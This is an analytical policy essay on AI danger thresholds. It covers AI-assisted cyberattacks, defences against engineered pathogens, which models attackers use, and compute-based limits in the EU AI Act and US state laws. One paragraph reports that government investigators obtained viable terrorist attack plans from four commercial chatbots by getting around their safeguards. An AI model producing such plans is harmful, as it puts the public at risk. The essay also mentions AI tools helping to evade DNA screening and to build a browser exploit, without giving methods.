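On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

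Other countries saw something similar. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That was about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. In early December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

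The rise in attacks fits the absolute view. It began in the month that government warnings about GLM-5.3 began, despite the existence of much better models. The timing is only suggestive, because attackers were also getting better tools and buying access to closed models. The total number of exploited flaws also fits the absolute view. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports VulnCheck figures showing that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of catalogued flaws. But the catalogue has more than doubled in a year, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

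However, if ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, as the NCSC's remark about good practice suggests, the models have not yet crossed a danger threshold for organisations that take those precautions, and those organisations don't need a frontier model to stay safe. The attacks also give some support to the marginal-risk view, since the attackers did with AI what they could already do without it. But a model that lets them do it faster and more cheaply still adds risk if many organisations neglect the precautions.

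Shortly before the October emergencies, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He expected existing trouble to accelerate, without a step change. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by this but admits he is nervous, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how people work with software. He adds that a flaw is only one part of an attack. For example, GLM-5.3 helped Epoch AI build an attack that steals files through Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the malicious website.

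What happened in October can't settle Lambert's claim about April, because defenders had spent five months repairing software by the time an open-weight model caught up. A leak in April would have taken those months away. The damage may have stayed small because of the repairs, which would mean the buffer worked, or because attackers struggle to turn flaws into profit, which would mean the buffer mattered less than Anthropic thought. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a third explanation in *AI #192*. He says most of the important hacks up to late October were done by people testing security rather than by criminals, and he thinks this luck will run out.

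### Preparing for an engineered pathogen

Toner's biological measures work at very different speeds. The quickest to update is probably DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the genes of dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve through software updates, but it will need more of them as the design tools get better.

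Getting every supplier to screen takes longer because it requires rules. The American government published a screening framework in 2024, but it bound only buyers with federal funding. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so protection depends more on the rules than on the software. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the oversight of high-risk research as a patchwork and reports researchers' warnings that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

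Surveillance makes every later measure more effective, though it can't prevent an attack. If cases double every week, a system that detects an outbreak three weeks sooner does so when it is an eighth of the size. The system has to be running before the outbreak starts. The virus behind COVID-19 had been spreading for weeks before Chinese authorities reported a cluster of cases on December 31, 2019.

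Developers cannot finish a vaccine for a new pathogen during the buffer, because they will not know which pathogen an attacker has chosen until the outbreak begins. Developing a COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has since set a goal of 100 days. Before an outbreak, people can build factories, prepare trials and develop vaccines or antivirals that work against whole families of viruses. The United States cut back on this preparation in August 2025, when its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design.

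Even if a vaccine takes only 100 days, an outbreak can grow very large in that time. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak at 100 cases, and the total doubles every week. It reaches about two million before the vaccine is ready. If masks and other precautions slow the doubling to once every three weeks, it reaches only about 2,700. Whether a fast vaccine arrives in time to help could therefore depend on protective equipment.

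A good mask filters most airborne pathogens, whether natural or engineered and whichever AI model helped design them, so a government can buy masks years ahead without forecasting what AI will be able to do. The obstacles are money and attention. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that a severe pandemic would require.

If Toner was right that the buffer for known pathogens had begun by 2025, it may already be ending, because an open-weight model has probably passed the level at which Anthropic first added its ASL-3 safeguards. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures only opinion, but two to three years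 would be long enough to fill a stockpile, and perhaps to pass a law requiring screening.

### Which models attackers would use

So far *L* has meant the lag of open-weight models, but attackers don't always have to wait for one. The attackers the NCSC described also bought access to other people's models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November report from the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If attackers can get around a closed model's safeguards, the buffer against them ends the day the developer releases it. *L* is therefore the shortest delay among the ways attackers can get access. Glasswing's five months were possible only because Anthropic had kept the model from the public.

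Terrorists so far seem to use whatever tools are available. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects terrorist groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, not frontier systems of their own, and expects the effects to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, looks for the causes of a future attack in specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. Including distributors makes sense if attackers might use an old model, because its developer may no longer have much control over who gets it.

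If an attacker succeeded with an old open-weight model, that would be strong evidence against the simplest relative view, because the attacker would have been far behind the frontier. If the attacker used a new commercial model instead, the attack would be evidence of weak safeguards more than evidence about thresholds.

### How much the difference between fields explains

The table compares the time that various defences take with a lag of roughly two to ten months.

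| Defence | Time it takes | Ready within the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a well-maintained browser | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Repairing open-source software | A month or so at best, but most flaws reported through Anthropic's programme have no confirmed fix | Sometimes |
| Replacing software in power grids and water systems | Years | No |
| Updating DNA screening software | Probably months | Perhaps |
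| Requiring all suppliers to screen | Years so far | No |
| Making a vaccine for a new pathogen | 11 months in 2020, counted from the outbreak | No |
| Stockpiling masks | Months to years, depending on spending | Only if buying starts early |

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different threats in mind: the relative view comes naturally to someone thinking of attacks on a browser, and a fixed danger level to someone thinking of a pandemic.

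But defences in software aren't always quicker than defences in biology. Control systems can take years to replace, while a mask protects against new pathogens without any update. The difference between the fields also doesn't explain why Lambert and Anthropic disagree, since both are discussing the same hacking models. They differ over how much harm attackers can do with the flaws they find. Toner worries about both fields, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, but they recommend different policies, mainly because they disagree about whether governments could keep a cheap capability out of attackers' hands for as long as the slowest defences need.

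## Whether limits on computing power can follow either kind of threshold

A government that wants to regulate dangerous models has to define in law which models its rules cover. Ideally the definition would refer to the dangerous capability itself, but developers can measure that only after training, and different tests can give very different results, as they do in biology. Several laws therefore define the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can estimate that number before training, outsiders can roughly check it, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

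Lawmakers knew that training computation was a rough substitute for capability. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls it one of the relevant approximations and provides only for an initial threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes computing power as a good target for regulation where rules on the inputs to AI are justified, but warns that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such rules.

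### Why a fixed number of operations is not a fixed capability

Suppose that training a model with a given capability takes *C* operations today and that algorithms become *k* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, training a model with the same capability takes *C*/*k*<sup>*t*</sup> operations, so the number of operations needed falls to a legal threshold of *T* after log(*C*/*T*)/log(*k*) years. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, close to the rate in the MIT brief on training costs, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 10<sup>25</sup> after about 2.1 years. The same drop takes 3.3 years if efficiency doubles each year and 1.4 years if it increases fivefold.

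A threshold that moves with the frontier stops tracking the capability even sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. The table assumes that this computation grows fourfold a year, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that a dangerous capability first appears in the largest training run of its day.

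| Years | Operations needed for the capability | Largest training run | Does a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> cover it? | Does a threshold at a tenth of the largest run cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | No | No |

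Both thresholds start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but after 11 months the moving threshold misses efficient new models that have the capability. To keep covering them, a threshold would have to fall to a third of its level every year. A threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> would fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after five years, close to the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the law would then apply to a great many small developers.

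A fixed number of operations is neither an absolute nor a relative threshold. As algorithms improve, models trained with just that many operations become more capable, but they improve more slowly than frontier models, which also gain from larger training runs.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took far more computation to train than GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5 but scored lower than both. If the estimates are right, an American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers only Grok 4, the weakest of the three, and Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold too. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for that model to fall below 10<sup>26</sup>.

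Developers and users can also add capability in ways that the count largely misses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three:

- A user can give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.
- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation.
- Anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it for a particular purpose, typically for less than 1% of the original computation.

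Extra computing power during use is especially hard for lawmakers to handle. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that it could raise a model below the legal threshold to the capability of models above it. This has limits, since a model as weak as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more computation. A law could count computation during use, but it would then have to classify the same model differently depending on who was running it and how.

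### The present rules

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed computing threshold with a relative definition of capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

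Measuring "high-impact capabilities" directly would require something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposes a method that condenses results from many benchmarks into a few numbers, which a regulator could use to identify the top-scoring models. The European test would then follow the frontier more closely, but it would still measure general ability rather than danger.

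Three American states use a higher number and add a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Computation test | Revenue test | How the numbers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The Commission can amend the threshold |
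| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heaviest duties | The legislature can amend the law, with yearly advice from a state department, first due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | The legislature can amend the law, with yearly recommendations from 2028 if officials have any |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | The legislature can amend the law, with yearly recommendations from 2029 if officials have any |

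None of the state laws bans a model for exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any developer whose model exceeds that number must publish basic information about its models and report serious safety incidents, but only those that also meet the revenue test must publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the New York law.

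The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A company with $100 million in revenue could publish an open-weight model as capable as a much larger company's without having to publish a safety framework. The test is also a fixed number, so it will cover more companies as the industry grows. Opponents of the Illinois bill raised this objection in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

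California's legislature said it meant to follow the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it. In the same findings, it accepted that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. This is close to the absolute view, although the legislature put off its response.

According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered a smaller model distilled from a large one if it had similar capabilities and cost more than $5 million in computing. That clause could have kept a capability covered when it reached some cheaper models, but the amended act does not include it.

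All three state laws also address marginal risk by excluding from their definition of catastrophic risk information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open-weight model, to show that its model's information adds nothing.

### Which way to move the number

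Whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold when they update it depends on its aim. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering a particular capability, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

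Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the consolidated text of July 2026.

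The American states can adjust less easily. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change the definitions directly, but the final law leaves this to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Officials must also give advice each year, with the purpose of keeping the definition of a frontier model matched to the frontier.

### How many models the thresholds cover

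Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected the total computing power available for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

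| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10<sup>25</sup> | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals while the last counts only new models, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the medians imply that the number of new models above 10<sup>25</sup> rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15 a year.

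The early evidence fits the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. By April 2025 Epoch AI's count was about 30, including six from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its range. There appears to be no reliable public count for 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which is at least consistent with the 32 new models the forecast implies for the year.

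The forecast's ranges contained all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence because Kumar and Manning built the forecast using data from those same years. Their database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Not every model counted would carry legal obligations, because some are never offered in Europe and others may not qualify as general-purpose.

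The number of models near the frontier has also been less steady than the medians. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A threshold set relative to the largest training run also depends on the size of that one run, which outsiders may have to guess. GPT-5 was just within a factor of ten of Grok 4 if Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but outside that range if Grok 4 took 7 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

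Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and that three of them will exceed 10<sup>28</sup>. Most of the 165 would be a distraction on the relative view, but they might still matter on the absolute view. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 2023, which is over a hundred times what GPT-4 took. Kumar and Manning say that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or the amount relative to the frontier.

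### Computation as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, supplemented by capability tests. The state laws work roughly this way, since a large developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must define its own capability thresholds and assess its models against them.

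In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker judged fixed thresholds much more harshly, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

The disagreement is partly about which errors matter. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work and later tests can clear it. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to run those tests. Better algorithms make such misses more common every year, so Hooker's criticism is strongest for existing capabilities that can be reproduced with little computing power. Heim and Koessler's case is strongest for a general capability that nobody has had before, which is likely to appear first in a very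 large training run.

Specialised biological models are an exception, because they can be dangerous without being large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate, lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but training AlphaFold took far fewer.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested another way to narrow the filter, which is to exempt models that are no more capable than ones already shown to be safe. Suppose tests show that a model scoring 150 on a suitable scale is safe. Developers can then release any model scoring up to 150 without further checks, however much computation it took. If a model scoring 165 also proves safe, the exemption rises to 165. If the next one, at 181, proves dangerous, the exemption stays at 165 however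 far the frontier advances.

This exemption comes closer to an absolute threshold than any count of operations does, and it doesn't require guessing the danger level in advance. But it needs tests of the relevant capability, not just of general ability. A finding of safety can also become outdated if new techniques make an old model more capable, or if its developer publishes it without filters.

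### Which danger each rule can address

| Rule | Danger that depends on closeness to the frontier | Danger that begins at a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of operations | Covers the leaders, along with more and more models far behind them | Can catch the first models to reach the level, but later misses efficient copies |
| Number tied to the largest training run | Covers the leaders and their closest rivals, if outsiders know how large that run was | Can catch the first models, but loses track of copies soonest |
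| Number that falls as algorithms improve | Covers far more models than it needs to | Keeps up for longest, but eventually covers too many developers to supervise |
| Capability test with an exemption for models shown to be safe | Covers the leaders, but also weaker models above the exemption | Fits best, if the tests are good and regulators can find every developer |

Rules based on large training runs are well suited to the danger of a small group misusing an exclusive lead, because the group would probably need one of those runs to gain that lead. The rules can mostly provide only a warning about a capability that is getting cheaper. If developers have to test the largest models and report what they find, other people learn that a dangerous capability exists some months before it is free to download, and can start preparing.
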